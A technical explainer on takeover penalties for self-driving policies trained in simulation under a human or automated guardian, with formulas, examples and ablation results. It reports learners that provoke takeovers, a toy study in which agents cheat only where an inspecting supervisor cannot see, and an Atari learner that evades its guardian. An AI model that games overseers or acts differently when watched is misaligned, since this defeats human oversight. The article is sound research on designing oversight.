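# Takeover penalties in learning to drive under a human or automated guardian

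## How a driving policy is trained under a guardian

A takeover penalty is a term in the training of a self-driving program that lowers the value of an action because a supervisor overrode it. Researchers use these penalties in methods where the program practices driving, mostly in simulation, while a supervisor watches and can take control. The program in training is the learner. The supervisor is the guardian, which may be a person, a better driving program or a set of hand-written rules. A takeover, which many sources call an intervention, is a stretch of driving in which the guardian, instead of the learner, controls the car.

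*Safe Driving via Expert Guided Policy Optimization* (Peng, Li and colleagues, 2021) models training on a driving lesson, in which an instructor sits ready to take over from a student with a learner's permit. A program that learns only by trial and error has to crash to learn the consequences of crashing. Copying recordings of a good driver avoids those crashes, but the program's small errors add up and lead it into situations the recordings don't cover. A guardian makes practice safer and corrects the learner where it goes wrong. But the learner may come to depend on the guardian, or even provoke takeovers, which the penalties are meant to prevent.

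### One time step

When a learner comes up behind a broken-down car in its lane, for example, the simulator passes it the current state, a description of the situation at that instant. In the experiments in *Efficient Learning of Safe Driving Policy via Human-AI Copilot Optimization* (Li, Peng and Zhou, 2022), the state contains the car's own steering, heading and speed, its distance from the road's edges, directions toward the destination, and 240 distance readings of the surroundings. The learner's policy, the function that turns states into actions, then proposes an action, which sets the amount of steering and of throttle or brake. Most of these policies are partly random. They assign a probability to each possible action and draw one according to those probabilities.

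Next the switch accepts or rejects the proposal. With a human guardian, the switch is the person's judgement. In expert-guided policy optimization, the method of Peng and colleagues' 2021 paper, the guardian is a trained policy, and the switch accepts the learner's action if the guardian's likelihood of choosing that action reaches a threshold. The guardian never steps in if the threshold is zero, and it drives all the time if the threshold is at its maximum.

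Only one of the two actions reaches the car; nothing blends them. If $I$ is 1 when the switch rejects the proposal and 0 when it accepts, the executed action is

$$\hat a = (1-I)\,a_L + I\,a_G$$

where $a_L$ is the learner's action and $a_G$ the guardian's. The simulator advances by one step, and the training program stores the transition: the state, the learner's proposal, the guardian's action if there was one, and the state that followed. Some methods store a reward as well. Li and colleagues' copilot method does without.

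During a takeover, the guardian's action determines the next state, so the stored data include the action the learner proposed but not where it would have led. Peng, Mo and colleagues (2025) point out in *Learning from Active Human Involvement through Proxy Value Propagation* that nobody can replay the rejected action in a real car to find out. A penalty on that action must therefore be based on something other than its consequences.

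Over many steps the two drivers produce a joint behavior, the mixed policy. In the form that Li, Peng and Zhou give it, with the symbols changed to match those above,

$$\pi_{\text{mix}}(a\mid s)=\bigl(1-I(s,a)\bigr)\,\pi_L(a\mid s)+F(s)\,\pi_G(a\mid s),\qquad F(s)=\int I(s,a')\,\pi_L(a'\mid s)\,da'$$

Here $\pi_L(a\mid s)$ is the probability that the learner proposes action $a$ in state $s$, and the factor before it removes proposals the switch would reject. $F(s)$ is the total probability of those rejected proposals, and so the chance of a takeover in that state. When a takeover happens, the guardian's policy $\pi_G$ determines the action. Suppose that behind the broken-down car the learner steers around it with probability 0.7 and holds its course with probability 0.3, that the switch rejects holding course, and that this guardian always brakes. Then $F(s)$ is 0.3, and the car brakes in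 30% of these encounters although the learner never brakes. With a human guardian the formula is only approximate, because it assumes that the switch responds to the action proposed in the same step, and people react late.

### Learning from the stored steps

A reward is a number that scores each step. In *MetaDrive* (Li, Peng and colleagues, 2021), a driving simulator built for this kind of research, the learner earns points for distance covered along the lane, a small bonus for speed, and 10 points for arriving. It loses 5 points for a crash or for leaving the road. Later rewards count for less, because each step of delay multiplies a reward by a discount factor $\gamma$. At the usual $\gamma$ of 0.99, arriving a hundred steps from now is worth about 37% of arriving at once.

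The action value $Q(s,a)$ is the discounted total reward the car can expect if it takes action $a$ in state $s$ and follows its policy from then on. Behind the broken-down car, changing lanes should have a high $Q$ and full throttle a low one. A neural network estimates these values, and training shifts the policy toward the actions with the highest estimates.

Temporal-difference learning trains that network without waiting for the drive to end. After each step, it moves the estimate $Q(s,a)$ toward a target, $y = r + \gamma\,Q(s',a')$, which is the reward just received plus the discounted estimate for the next state and action. A crash first lowers the value of the action just before it. Later updates pass part of that reduction to the action before that one, and then to still earlier actions, until it reaches those taken when the car could still have changed lanes comfortably. A takeover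 penalty can lower the values of earlier actions in the same way.

The program stores the transitions in a replay buffer and samples them repeatedly, so one near miss at a junction can contribute to many updates. Learning is off-policy when the policy that collected the data differs from the one being trained, a distinction that *An Invitation to Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023) explains for newcomers. Guarded training needs off-policy methods because the guardian controls the car for part of every drive.

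Off-policy learning is known to be prone to overestimating the value of actions missing from the buffer. If the buffer contains only braking at a certain obstacle, the network has no data on swerving onto the verge at speed and may, by accident, rate the swerve far too highly. A policy that chooses the highest-valued action will tend to choose overrated ones. *Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Kumar, Zhou and colleagues, 2020) notes that ordinary reinforcement learning corrects such errors by trying the action and observing the result. A guardian prevents this correction when it blocks the swerve.

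Their remedy, conservative Q-learning, pushes values down for actions the current policy would choose and up for actions present in the data. Peng and colleagues adapted it to takeovers in expert-guided policy optimization. The program minimizes

$$\beta\Bigl(\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi_L}[Q(s,a)]-\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi_G}[Q(s,a)]\Bigr)+\tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}\bigl[(y-Q(s,a))^2\bigr]$$

The bracket averages over takeover steps only. Minimizing it lowers $Q$ for the learner's actions and raises it for the guardian's, and the two terms cancel once the learner acts as the guardian would. The last term is ordinary temporal-difference learning over all steps, and $\beta$ sets the balance between it and the bracket. The conservative term gave a modest gain in that study. Without it, success in testing fell from 85% to 80%, with run-to-run spreads of 5 and 8 points respectively.

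### Guardians and what they leave behind

Human guardians supervise from a desk. In Li and colleagues' copilot experiments, a person watched the simulated car, kept their hands on a steering wheel, and pressed a paddle to take over. Training lasted about 50 minutes and 30,000 steps, and the human drove for about 8,300 of those steps. Human supervision is expensive and people tire, so most experiments with human guardians involve one person and few repetitions.

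A trained expert policy has no such limits. The one that Peng and colleagues used in 2021 was trained at length with a reward that heavily punished dangerous driving, but it still reached its destination in only 86% of test drives. Rule-based guardians are programs with explicit conditions. The driving simulator CARLA has a safety module built on a library of such rules (*A Survey on Simulators for Testing Self-Driving Cars*, 2021). Others have information that the learner lacks. The program in *RoG-DAgger* (Zhong, Sicking and colleagues, 2026) uses the simulator's own information about surrounding traffic, follows a precomputed route and responds to most predicted collisions by braking fully.

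The mechanism that decides when to take over can be separate from the driver that takes over. When Peng and colleagues kept their trained expert but used simple distance rules to decide when it stepped in, the learner's success rate fell from 85% to 57%, which they attribute to the difficulty of writing rules for every danger. In robotics, *UniIntervene++* (2026) uses a learned agent to time takeovers, make corrections and return control, with a human as the last resort.

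Takeovers by a human or automated guardian produce partial demonstrations, which are fragments of good driving that begin where the learner got into difficulty and end when the guardian hands back control. They are useful because they start from states the learner actually reaches, but they start late. In *RLIF*, Luo, Dong and colleagues (2023) give the example of a safety driver who slams on the brakes just before a collision. A learner that copies the driver will learn to slam on the brakes, when it should have learned to avoid that situation. Zhong and colleagues address this problem by computing what the car should have done in the moments before the takeover and adding those plans to the training data.

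### Learning from takeovers without a penalty

A driving policy can learn from takeovers through imitation alone, and can come to need fewer of them without a penalty. *HG-DAgger* (Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues, 2018) is the standard example. In its predecessor, DAgger, a weighted coin toss decided at every step whether the human or the learner drove, which made the controls feel laggy and worsened the human's driving. Kelly and colleagues instead let the human take over at will and keep control until the car was safe. They saved only the human's actions during those recoveries, added them to the earlier demonstrations and retrained the learner to imitate all of them. The task was to weave between parked cars on a two-lane road, in simulation and in a real car facing simulated obstacles. By the last round, the learner needed so little help that the human supplied fewer corrections than planned.

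Intervention-weighted regression trains on the learner's own steps as well as the human's corrections. Mandlekar, Xu and colleagues developed it for robot-arm tasks, such as putting a pod into a coffee machine, in *Human-in-the-Loop Imitation Learning using Remote Teleoperation* (2020). They worried that a learner retrained only on corrections would change so much that it made entirely new mistakes. Their program draws equal numbers of human and learner steps for each update and imitates both. If the human supplied a tenth of the data, each human step counts nine times as much as a learner step. The program still imitates the learner's last move before a takeover, with nothing to mark it as bad.

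Later studies used both methods as baselines for the penalty methods, which mostly outperformed them. In Li and colleagues' copilot study, HG-DAgger reached the destination in 4% of test drives and intervention-weighted regression in 64%, against 83% for their own method. In CARLA, Peng, Mo and colleagues measured 47% and 60% for the two baselines and 73% for proxy value propagation. These comparisons do not isolate the effect of the penalty, because the winning methods also learn values and plan beyond the next action. The baselines also often had a single run each. Imitation from takeovers is still used. In 2026, Zhong and colleagues used it to improve an already capable driving model, raising its driving score on a set of long routes from 22 to 45.

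### Simulators, measures and the test alone

Most of the evidence comes from two simulators, MetaDrive and CARLA. MetaDrive assembles roads at random from blocks such as curves, roundabouts and intersections, so researchers have an unlimited supply of maps. Its builders found that a learner trained on a single map does far worse on new ones. Its graphics are plain, and it runs fast, at around 300 frames a second. CARLA (Dosovitskiy, Ros and colleagues, 2017) offers realistic towns with pedestrians, weather and camera images. The original version had one town for training and a smaller one for testing. *A Graph-based Framework for Coverage Analysis in Autonomous Driving* (2026) still describes CARLA as a standard platform.

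The success rate is the share of drives in which the car reaches its destination; CARLA's original tests also set a time limit. Safety cost counts crashes, usually one point each, and in MetaDrive's safety tasks the drive continues after a crash. Judging a policy requires both numbers. In Peng and colleagues' 2021 tests, a policy that copied recorded driving had the lowest safety cost, 0.13 per drive, but it drove at only 15 km/h and reached its destination 57% of the time.

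Two further measures describe the guardian's workload. The takeover rate is the share of time steps in which the guardian drives, and the takeover frequency is the number of separate takeovers per drive or per unit of time. One long takeover and ten short ones can give the same rate. Sources use these terms inconsistently. *AURA* (2026), on shared control in urban navigation, reports a "frequency" that counts frames under human control, and the "intervention frequency" in expert-guided policy optimization also counts time steps.

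Every measurement taken during training describes the mixed policy of learner and guardian, so it doesn't show what the learner can do alone. Peng and colleagues proved an upper limit on the expected failures of this pair in expert-guided training, which depends on how reliable the guardian is and how strict the switch is. The learner can perform much worse without the guardian. In the copilot study, a car trained with HG-DAgger crashed about 38 times in some 50,000 training steps with a human on guard. Alone on the test roads, the same learner crashed 2.4 times per drive and almost never reached its destination. The main studies therefore test the learner without the guardian, on roads it has not seen.

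Reliance is the gap between the two conditions:

$$\text{reliance} = \text{performance with the guardian} - \text{performance alone}$$

A learner that completes 95% of drives with the guardian and 60% without it has a reliance of 35 percentage points. The comparison is fair only if the learner drives the same roads in both cases.

Takeover penalties aim to shrink that gap, and they come in three main forms. Expert-guided policy optimization counts the steps the guardian takes and tries to keep the total under a set limit. Human-AI copilot optimization penalizes each takeover once, at the step that triggered it, and Luo and colleagues do much the same by giving a reward of −1 to the step just before the takeover. Proxy value propagation labels the overridden action with a value of −1 and the human's replacement action with +1.

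## Why a learner without a penalty may provoke takeovers

Reinforcement learning credits an action with the rewards that follow it. When a guardian takes over after a mistake, the mistake can get some of the credit for the good driving that follows. Peng and colleagues warn in their 2021 paper on expert-guided policy optimization that a learner could collect high rewards by constantly driving dangerously so that the expert always took over, and then be unable to finish a drive by itself. They call this deceiving the guardian, but it can happen without intent if training assigns a higher value to provoking a takeover than to the learner's own careful driving.

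### Where the credit goes

Suppose a learner has drifted to the edge of the road. It can steer back, which the guardian accepts, or carry on over the edge, which the guardian overrides. Leaving the road would end the drive and cost 5 points. If the learner steers back it keeps control and, being a mediocre driver, can expect 6 points from the rest of the drive. If the guardian takes over and drives the rest of the way, the car earns 8. (These totals are invented for illustration.)

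The training program might store the overridden step under the action the learner proposed, along with the reward and next state that the guardian's action produced. In that record, carrying on over the edge led to 8 points. Temporal-difference learning moves the value of that action toward 8, although the action is worth −5 without the guardian, and the learner comes to choose it over steering back. The learned preference is correct while the guardian is there, because heading over the edge then earns more.

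Storing the step under the executed action avoids the false record. The 8 points are credited to the guardian's steering correction, and nothing is recorded about what going over the edge would have earned. Expert-guided policy optimization and human-AI copilot optimization both use executed actions for temporal-difference learning. HIL-SERL, a robot-learning system that *UniIntervene++* describes, stores the human's corrective steps in two buffers, one for demonstrations and one for the robot's ordinary practice.

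Credit can still reach the learner through the step before the takeover, because the target for that step depends on which next action the program uses. If it uses the guardian's action, the move that brought the car to the edge gets a target of 0.99 × 8, or about 7.9, ignoring any reward on the step itself. Without a guardian, the learner would have gone over the edge, and the same move would have been worth about −5.

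The program can instead use the action that the learner would choose next. It then has to estimate the value of going over the edge, which the guardian always blocks. Networks tend to overrate actions they have no data on, and this is a particular risk here because much of the network's data from the edge shows the guardian recovering successfully.

Methods that score whole attempts have a cruder version of the same problem. *Hierarchical Advantage Weighting for Online RL Fine-Tuning of VLAs* (2026) addresses it in robot policies that learn from the success or failure of each attempt. If a human rescues an attempt and it succeeds, crediting every step reinforces the mistakes that led to the rescue. If the attempt fails anyway, blaming every step also penalizes the human's corrections. The paper proposes applying the outcome only to the steps after the last intervention and using the human's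 steps as demonstrations.

Late takeovers make it harder to tell which recent actions caused them. *Improving Policy Learning from Delayed Interventions* (2026) infers these actions from the timing and location of takeovers, so that training doesn't penalize other actions too heavily.

### When value comes only from takeovers

Human-AI copilot optimization has no task reward, so it learns proxy values for actions from the human's behavior. In each state where the human takes over, training raises the value of the human's action and lowers the value of the learner's, and these values then pass back to earlier steps. A stretch of road where the human never takes over has no comparable source of value.

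Suppose the human's correction at the road's edge has reached a proxy value of 1. If the learner's preferred action there comes to resemble the correction, or if the network doesn't distinguish the two, that value starts to pass back to earlier actions. An action ten steps earlier that leads to the edge is then worth about $0.99^{10}$, or 0.90. An action that leads down an open road with no takeover ahead is worth close to 0, ignoring the method's bonus for varied actions, so the learner is drawn toward the takeover state.

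Lowering the value of the overridden action only partly prevents this. It makes the edge unattractive while the learner would choose that action there, but it doesn't penalize the learner for reaching the edge. Li and colleagues attribute the problem to proxy values that describe the mixed policy rather than the learner. They therefore estimate future takeover costs separately and subtract them when training the policy. *HAIM-DRL* (2024), a later driving method, also ranks the human's action above all others in takeover states and subtracts a separate takeover value.

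Learners trained with proxy value propagation drive well alone, even though the method also assigns high values to takeover states and has no separate takeover cost. One difference is that it labels overridden actions −1, whereas copilot optimization only pushes their value below that of the human's actions.

Peng, Mo and colleagues, who developed proxy value propagation, ran into provoked takeovers when they tried a simpler idea. They gave the learner a reward of +1 for every step the human drove. They could not add a reward of −1 for overridden actions, because temporal-difference learning needs the state that followed an action, and a blocked action has none. At a discount factor of 0.99, a hundred steps of human driving gave a discounted return of about 63, while a hundred faultless steps by the learner gave zero. The learner constantly misbehaved to keep the human taking over, and it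 learned nothing useful however much the human helped. They report no scores or number of runs for this preliminary experiment, but the outcome is what one would expect from these rewards.

### Training without the penalty

Better evidence comes from ablations, in which researchers remove one component of a method and train again. Both driving studies removed the part that limits takeovers and tested the learner alone in MetaDrive.

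| Method | Version | Runs | Return | Success rate | Safety cost per drive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert-guided policy optimization (2021) | With penalty | 5 | 388 | 0.85 | 0.56 |
| | Without penalty | 5 | 38 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| Human-AI copilot optimization (2022) | With penalty | 3 | 349 | 0.83 | 0.79 |
| | Without penalty | 1 | 85 | 0.00 | 1.07 |

In the expert-guided study, takeovers became extremely frequent during training, and the learner drove straight toward the road boundary. It repeatedly left the road in tests. The five runs hardly differed, with a spread of under 4 points in return and none in success or safety cost. The copilot learner also drove straight at the boundary, but that result comes from one run with one human.

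Both ablations kept the training term that lowers the value of overridden actions relative to the guardian's actions, but that term alone did not prevent the collapse.

Provocation may not be the whole explanation. A guardian that corrects every mistake near the edge also hides the consequences, so the learner may never find out how to drive there. That could explain why a car drifts to the edge and fails to recover. It explains less well why a car heads directly for the edge, as both of these cars did. Provocation also fits the surge in takeovers. Neither study included an experiment to separate the two causes.

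### Which algorithms respond to overrides

Langlois and Everitt (2021), in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, give a general account of learning under overrides. They start from the Markov decision process, the standard model of reinforcement learning. It consists of a set of states $S$, a set of actions $A$, the probabilities $P_S$ of moving from one state to another, a reward function $R$ and a discount factor $\gamma$. In that model, whatever action the policy selects is the one that happens. A modified-action Markov decision process adds a rule for what happens instead:

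$$\widetilde{M}=(S,A,P_S,P_A,R,\gamma)$$

Here $P_A(a\mid\pi,s)$ is the probability that the environment receives action $a$ in state $s$ when the learner's policy is $\pi$. It equals $\pi(a\mid s)$ without overrides and is the mixed policy when there is a guardian. Because $P_A$ can depend on the whole policy, the model also covers a supervisor who inspects a program before letting it act.

When the learner proposes an action, it doesn't know whether the guardian will override it. *Discovering Agents* (2022) redraws Langlois and Everitt's causal diagram to make this explicit. Any tendency to seek or avoid overrides must therefore come from training, and depends on how the algorithm computes its targets.

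Q-learning assumes that the highest-valued action comes next. Sarsa, another standard algorithm, uses the next action actually taken, which is ambiguous when the proposed and executed actions differ. Langlois and Everitt therefore define virtual Sarsa, which draws the next action from the learner's policy, and empirical Sarsa, which uses the executed action. They also study evolution strategies, which try out whole policies and favor those with the highest total reward.

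| Algorithm | Next action in the target | Response to overrides |
|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | The highest-valued action | Ignores them |
| Virtual Sarsa | An action drawn from the learner's policy | Ignores them |
| Empirical Sarsa | The executed action | Takes future overrides into account when choosing where to go, but ignores the override of the current action |
| Evolution strategies | None, since they score whole policies | Adapt both where the learner goes and what it proposes |

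They tested these predictions in a small artificial task. The program chose between doing a job in simulation and doing it for real. Honest work earned 0 points in simulation and 2 for real, and exploiting a flaw in the scoring earned one point more in either case. Whenever the program chose the real job, a supervisor first simulated its policy. If the policy cheated in the simulation, the supervisor forced the program to abort the real job, and the program lost 3 points.

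Q-learning and virtual Sarsa learned to choose the real job and cheat, and were repeatedly caught. Empirical Sarsa learned to choose the simulation, where it could cheat without being stopped. Evolution strategies found a policy that worked without cheating in simulation but cheated in reality. Each algorithm arrived at the same policy in all of its 100 runs.

Agents lose points for being overridden in that task, so the algorithms that responded to overrides learned to avoid them. If the guardian drives better than the learner, the incentive reverses, and the same algorithms would tend to provoke takeovers. Langlois and Everitt mention this setting. If a supervisor keeps a car on the road during training but won't be there afterwards, the policy should not learn to rely on the help.

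Their analysis also shows why it matters how the program stores an overridden step. If it records the learner's original action, the override becomes part of the environment, and even Q-learning and virtual Sarsa learn to account for it. This is how the learner in the earlier example could earn the guardian's 8 points by choosing to go over the edge.

Under this theory, the two driving methods should have been fairly safe without a penalty, because both learn from executed actions and draw the next action from the learner's policy, as virtual Sarsa does. But the proofs assume a table with a separate entry for every state and action, and a learner that tries every action in every state infinitely often. A guardian prevents some of those trials, so the missing values have to be extrapolated by a neural network. Copilot optimization departs further from the theory, because takeovers change its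 action values directly.

### Early charges for interventions

Researchers penalized learners for interventions before the driving ablations appeared. In *Trial without Error* (Saunders, Sastry and colleagues, 2017), a person watched a program learn Atari games for about four and a half hours and blocked any action that would cause a "catastrophe", such as losing a life on the first level of *Road Runner*. The person substituted a safe action and replaced the reward for that step with a penalty. A neural network trained on the person's decisions then took over as guardian.

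From the learner's side, its own proposed action led to the penalty and then to any reward that followed the rescue, so the penalty had to outweigh that reward. In *Pong* the penalty exceeded the best total the program could achieve by 46 points, and in *Road Runner* by 15,000. In *Space Invaders* the learning algorithm reduced every reward to +1 or −1, so a large penalty was impossible.

The guardian prevented every catastrophe in *Pong* and *Space Invaders*. In *Road Runner* it cut deaths from 0.005 to 0.0001 per frame. Even with the penalty, the program still needed the guardian. After mastering *Pong*, it attempted a forbidden move about once in every hundred games. Saunders and colleagues attribute these attempts to forgetting. As the program stops making forbidden moves, it stops receiving the penalty, and further training can make it forget to avoid those moves. The attempts stopped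 when they turned learning off and made the program always take its most probable action.

In *Road Runner*, an early version of the guardian failed because the learner found a way around it. The learner could score more by dying at the right moment and repeating the first level, where points were easier to earn than on the second. The guardian blocked the usual way of doing this, but after 16 million frames the learner began waiting to be killed in the top right corner of the screen, a position the guardian apparently did not recognize as dangerous. Training led the driving learners to seek takeovers, but it led this one to evade the guardian because overrides kept it from earning extra points.

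In *Intervention Aided Reinforcement Learning for Safe and Practical Policy Optimization in Navigation*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2018) trained a drone to fly between obstacles and subtracted 5 points for every step on which the guardian was in control. Without the penalty, the drone could earn at most 7 points a step, by flying toward its goal at 0.2 meters per second. It could therefore earn at most 2 points on an overridden step, less than the 5 it earned by merely hovering under its own control, so it gained nothing by provoking the guardian.

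The policy update excluded the overridden steps because the learner had not chosen those actions, but values still passed back through them. The penalty therefore lowered the value of whatever the learner had done just before the guardian stepped in.

The learner performed acceptably with the guardian present. Alone in simulation, it collided in 42% of tests, compared with 22.5% for a learner trained by ordinary reinforcement learning, which had experienced collisions in training. It had learned to avoid interventions, but not what to do once it was in danger. When Wang and colleagues also trained it to imitate the guardian's actions during interventions, collisions fell to zero. These figures come from ten obstacle layouts and are averaged over the last five evaluations. Interventions also became much rarer on a real drone, but it was not tested without the guardian because that would have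 been too dangerous.

A penalty for interventions can also teach a learner to avoid the task. Pronovost, Khetarpal and Srinivasa (2026), in *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions*, studied a simulated lander whose supervisor stopped it if it descended too fast near the ground. RLIF, which learns only from a penalty for interventions, taught the lander to stay away from the ground. How well such a penalty works depends on how much the interventions reveal. Only the best policy escapes intervention when the supervisor rejects every action except the best one, but many policies, including useless ones, escape it when the supervisor rejects only a single bad move. Pronovost and colleagues therefore start from a policy that already encodes some knowledge of the task and penalize departures from it as well as interventions.

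In expert-guided policy optimization, the guardian takes over whenever the learner picks an action that the expert would be unlikely to choose, so takeovers gave the learner a lot of information about how to drive. When Peng and colleagues set the task reward to zero and left takeovers as the only signal, the learner still completed 79% of its test drives.

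## A takeover budget with a self-adjusting price

Saunders et al. and Wang et al. chose the size of their penalties before training, and the right size depended on how much reward the learner could earn. In expert-guided policy optimization, Peng et al. instead set a limit on how much the guardian may drive, and the training program adjusts the penalty according to how far the guardian's driving is above or below that limit.

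### Which actions the guardian rejects

The switch accepts the learner's proposal $a_L$ only if the guardian's policy $\pi_G$ gives it a high enough likelihood:

$$\pi_G(a_L\mid s)\ \ge\ \eta$$

The threshold $\eta$ is the confidence level. This rule measures agreement with the guardian rather than danger, so it can block a safe action that the guardian would be unlikely to choose.

How strict the rule is depends on the guardian as well as on $\eta$. Suppose the guardian's steering choices follow a bell curve centered on straight ahead, on a scale where full lock is 1. If the curve has a standard deviation of 0.2 and $\eta$ is 0.05, the switch accepts any steering within about 0.54 of straight ahead. With a standard deviation of 0.05, it accepts only steering within about 0.16. Xue, Peng and colleagues (2023) had this problem in *Guarded Policy Optimization with Imperfect Online Demonstrations*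 when they tried guardians trained with different algorithms. One guardian was less random than the others, and the switch rejected so many of the learner's actions that training went very badly.

### From a budget to a price

Let $I_t$ be 1 if the guardian drives at step $t$ and 0 if the learner does. The learner should earn as much reward as possible within a takeover budget $C$:

$$\max_{\pi_L}\ \mathbb{E}\Bigl[\sum_t \gamma^t r_t\Bigr]\quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathbb{E}\Bigl[\sum_t \gamma^t I_t\Bigr]\le C$$

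Peng and colleagues set the budget to 20 time steps. Their 200,000 training steps equal 11 hours of driving, so a step lasts about a fifth of a second and the budget allows about four seconds of guardian driving. An episode can last up to 1,500 steps, or five minutes.

Ordinary reinforcement learning maximizes a single number and has no place for a separate limit. A Lagrange multiplier, written $\lambda$, turns the limit into a price:

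$$\max_{\pi_L}\ \min_{\lambda\ge 0}\ \mathbb{E}\Bigl[\sum_t \gamma^t r_t-\lambda\Bigl(\sum_t \gamma^t I_t-C\Bigr)\Bigr]$$

Each takeover step now subtracts $\lambda$ points from the reward. If the learner is over budget, the bracket after $\lambda$ is positive, and the minimization raises $\lambda$. If the learner is under budget, $\lambda$ falls toward zero. In theory, there is a value of $\lambda$ at which the best policy also solves the original problem.

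In the earlier example of the learner at the road's edge, steering back earned 6 points and provoking a takeover earned 8. Suppose the guardian would drive for 30 steps after a takeover, and the learner would need no help if it steered back. At a discount factor of 0.99, those 30 steps count as about 26. The takeover earns 2 more points than steering back but incurs a penalty of about $26\lambda$, so steering back is better if the price $\lambda$ is above about 0.08.

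To apply the price, the program trains a second value network, the takeover critic $Q^C(s,a)$, to estimate the discounted number of takeover steps from an action onward. The critic uses temporal-difference learning, with $I_t$ in place of the reward. It has to look ahead because, as Pronovost and colleagues point out, an action that the guardian accepts can still lead to a state where a takeover is unavoidable. Keeping the two critics separate also helps when the price changes quickly, because a single network trained on reward minus charges would have to relearn its estimates after every change.

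If the takeover critic learns from the executed actions, as the paper's formulas imply, it assigns the penalty to the guardian's action rather than the rejected proposal. The penalty then works mainly by propagating back to the earlier actions that led to the takeover. Xue and colleagues' own method penalizes those earlier actions directly, by subtracting a fixed 1 point from any step that leads to a state where the guardian drives.

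The learner's policy minimizes a loss that combines both critics:

$$L(\pi_L)=\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi_L}\bigl[-Q(s,a)+\alpha\log\pi_L(a\mid s)+\lambda\,(Q^C(s,a)-C)\bigr]$$

The $-Q$ term pushes the policy toward actions with high expected reward. The term with $\alpha$ keeps the policy somewhat random so that it continues to explore. This term comes from soft actor-critic, the off-policy algorithm the method builds on. The last term penalizes expected takeovers.

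The constant $C$ does not depend on the policy, so it affects the policy's updates only through $\lambda$. If $\lambda$ were fixed, raising the budget from 20 to 200 would not change the learner's driving.

### How the controller sets the price

The usual way to adjust $\lambda$ is to add a small multiple of the current excess after each round of training. *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods* (Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel, 2020) showed why this tends to oscillate. Because $\lambda$ is a running total of past excesses, it is still low when violations begin and still high after they stop. In the paper's simulated robot tasks, $\lambda$ rose and fell about a quarter of a cycle behind the violations.

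Their remedy is a PID controller, a standard tool in engineering, which also responds to the size of the current excess and to how fast it is changing. Peng and colleagues adopted it because the usual update made their training highly unstable. If $\delta$ is the average number of takeover steps per episode minus $C$, the controller sets

$$\lambda = K_p\,\delta + K_i\sum\delta + K_d\,\Delta\delta$$

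where the sum runs over all updates so far and $\Delta\delta$ is the change since the last one. The published gains are $K_p=5$, $K_i=0.01$ and $K_d=0.1$.

Suppose the guardian drove for an average of 60 steps per episode at the last update and 50 at this one, and that the excesses so far add up to 400. The current excess is $50-20=30$, and it has changed by $-10$. The new price is

$$\lambda = 5\times 30 + 0.01\times 400 + 0.1\times(-10) = 150+4-1 = 153$$

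The finished learner earned about 388 points per drive in tests, so three takeover steps, with a penalty of 153 points each, would outweigh the reward for a whole drive.

If the average then falls to 18 steps at the next update, the excess is $-2$, the running total is 398 and the change is $-32$, which gives $\lambda=-10+3.98-3.2$, or about $-9$. A negative price would reward the learner for takeovers and bring back the incentive to provoke them. Stooke and colleagues prevent this by replacing any negative result with zero. Peng and colleagues' printed formula has no such step, although their problem statement requires $\lambda\ge 0$.

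With these gains, the price depends mostly on the current excess. One takeover step over budget adds as much to the price as an accumulated excess of 500. The price is therefore usually near zero within the budget and rises by about 5 points for every step beyond it. The formula as printed gives $\lambda$ itself, so the usual update corresponds to the accumulated term. Peng and colleagues instead equate that update with the proportional term, $K_p\delta$, which would be correct only if the formula gave the change in $\lambda$.

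The constraint discounts later takeovers, but the controller uses a raw count. Twenty takeover steps that begin at step 300 use up the whole budget in the raw count but add up to less than 1 after discounting. The raw count can never be smaller than the discounted one, so a learner that keeps the raw count within budget also satisfies the constraint. In practice, the budget is therefore stricter than the formula suggests, especially for takeovers late in a drive.

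The gains don't carry over automatically to a task with different rewards. Stooke and colleagues note that if every reward becomes ten times larger, the right penalty does too, and the gains have to grow with it. Researchers don't have to choose the penalty when it adjusts itself, but they still have to choose a budget and three gains.

### Results on unseen roads

Peng and colleagues trained the learner in MetaDrive on 100 road scenes and tested it without the guardian on 50 others. They repeated each experiment with five random seeds. The learner received points for progress toward the destination and 20 more for arriving. The reward did not include the safety cost, so the learner had to rely mainly on the guardian to learn to avoid crashes.

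The comparison included ordinary reinforcement learning with a penalty for crashes, and safe reinforcement learning, which limits crashes much as a takeover budget limits takeovers. It also included methods that learned from 250,000 steps of the guardian's own driving.

| Method | Success rate | Safety cost per drive |
|---|---|---|
| The guardian itself | 0.86 ± 0.05 | 1.26 ± 0.57 |
| Expert-guided policy optimization | 0.85 ± 0.05 | 0.56 ± 0.35 |
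| Soft actor-critic, crash penalty | 0.68 ± 0.10 | 8.68 ± 3.34 |
| Soft actor-critic, crash limit | 0.65 ± 0.14 | 2.21 ± 1.08 |
| Proximal policy optimization, crash limit | 0.43 ± 0.21 | 1.03 ± 0.34 |
| Conservative Q-learning on recorded driving | 0.72 ± 0.11 | 0.24 ± 0.30 |
| DAgger | 0.66 ± 0.12 | 0.67 ± 0.23 |
| Copying recorded driving | 0.57 ± 0.12 | 0.13 ± 0.17 |

The learner matched its guardian's success rate at less than half the safety cost. It averaged 27.5 km/h, so it didn't do this by driving very slowly, as the policy that copied recorded driving did. It had almost no crashes during training.

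The first three reinforcement-learning baselines scored lower partly because they had no access to the guardian. The methods that learned from the guardian's driving are a fairer comparison, and the best of them reached 72%. These methods had neither live correction nor a takeover penalty, though DAgger let the learner share control during data collection.

The 200,000 steps also exclude the guardian's own training. The guardian trained in batches of 160,000 steps, each almost as large as the learner's entire training. For a similar experiment, *Data-Efficient Learning from Human Interventions for Mobile Robots* (2025) used a MetaDrive expert that had trained for 20 million steps but succeeded in only about 80% of drives.

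Takeovers were frequent at first and became rarer as the learner improved. But a budget of 20 doesn't guarantee that takeovers will fall to 20. Xue and colleagues reran the method with the same budget and gains, allowing episodes of up to 2,000 steps, and found that the takeover rate stayed high. They attribute this to the switch, which intervenes whenever the learner's action differs enough from the guardian's, even if the learner's action would have worked.

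### Training without the controller or the reward

Without a takeover penalty, the learner never reached its destination. When Peng and colleagues kept the penalty but adjusted it with the usual update instead of the controller, the learner succeeded in 67% of drives, with a spread of 10 points. Even a badly regulated penalty therefore prevented total failure, and the controller raised the success rate by another 18 points. Safety cost hardly changed, at 0.59 per drive without the controller and 0.56 with it.

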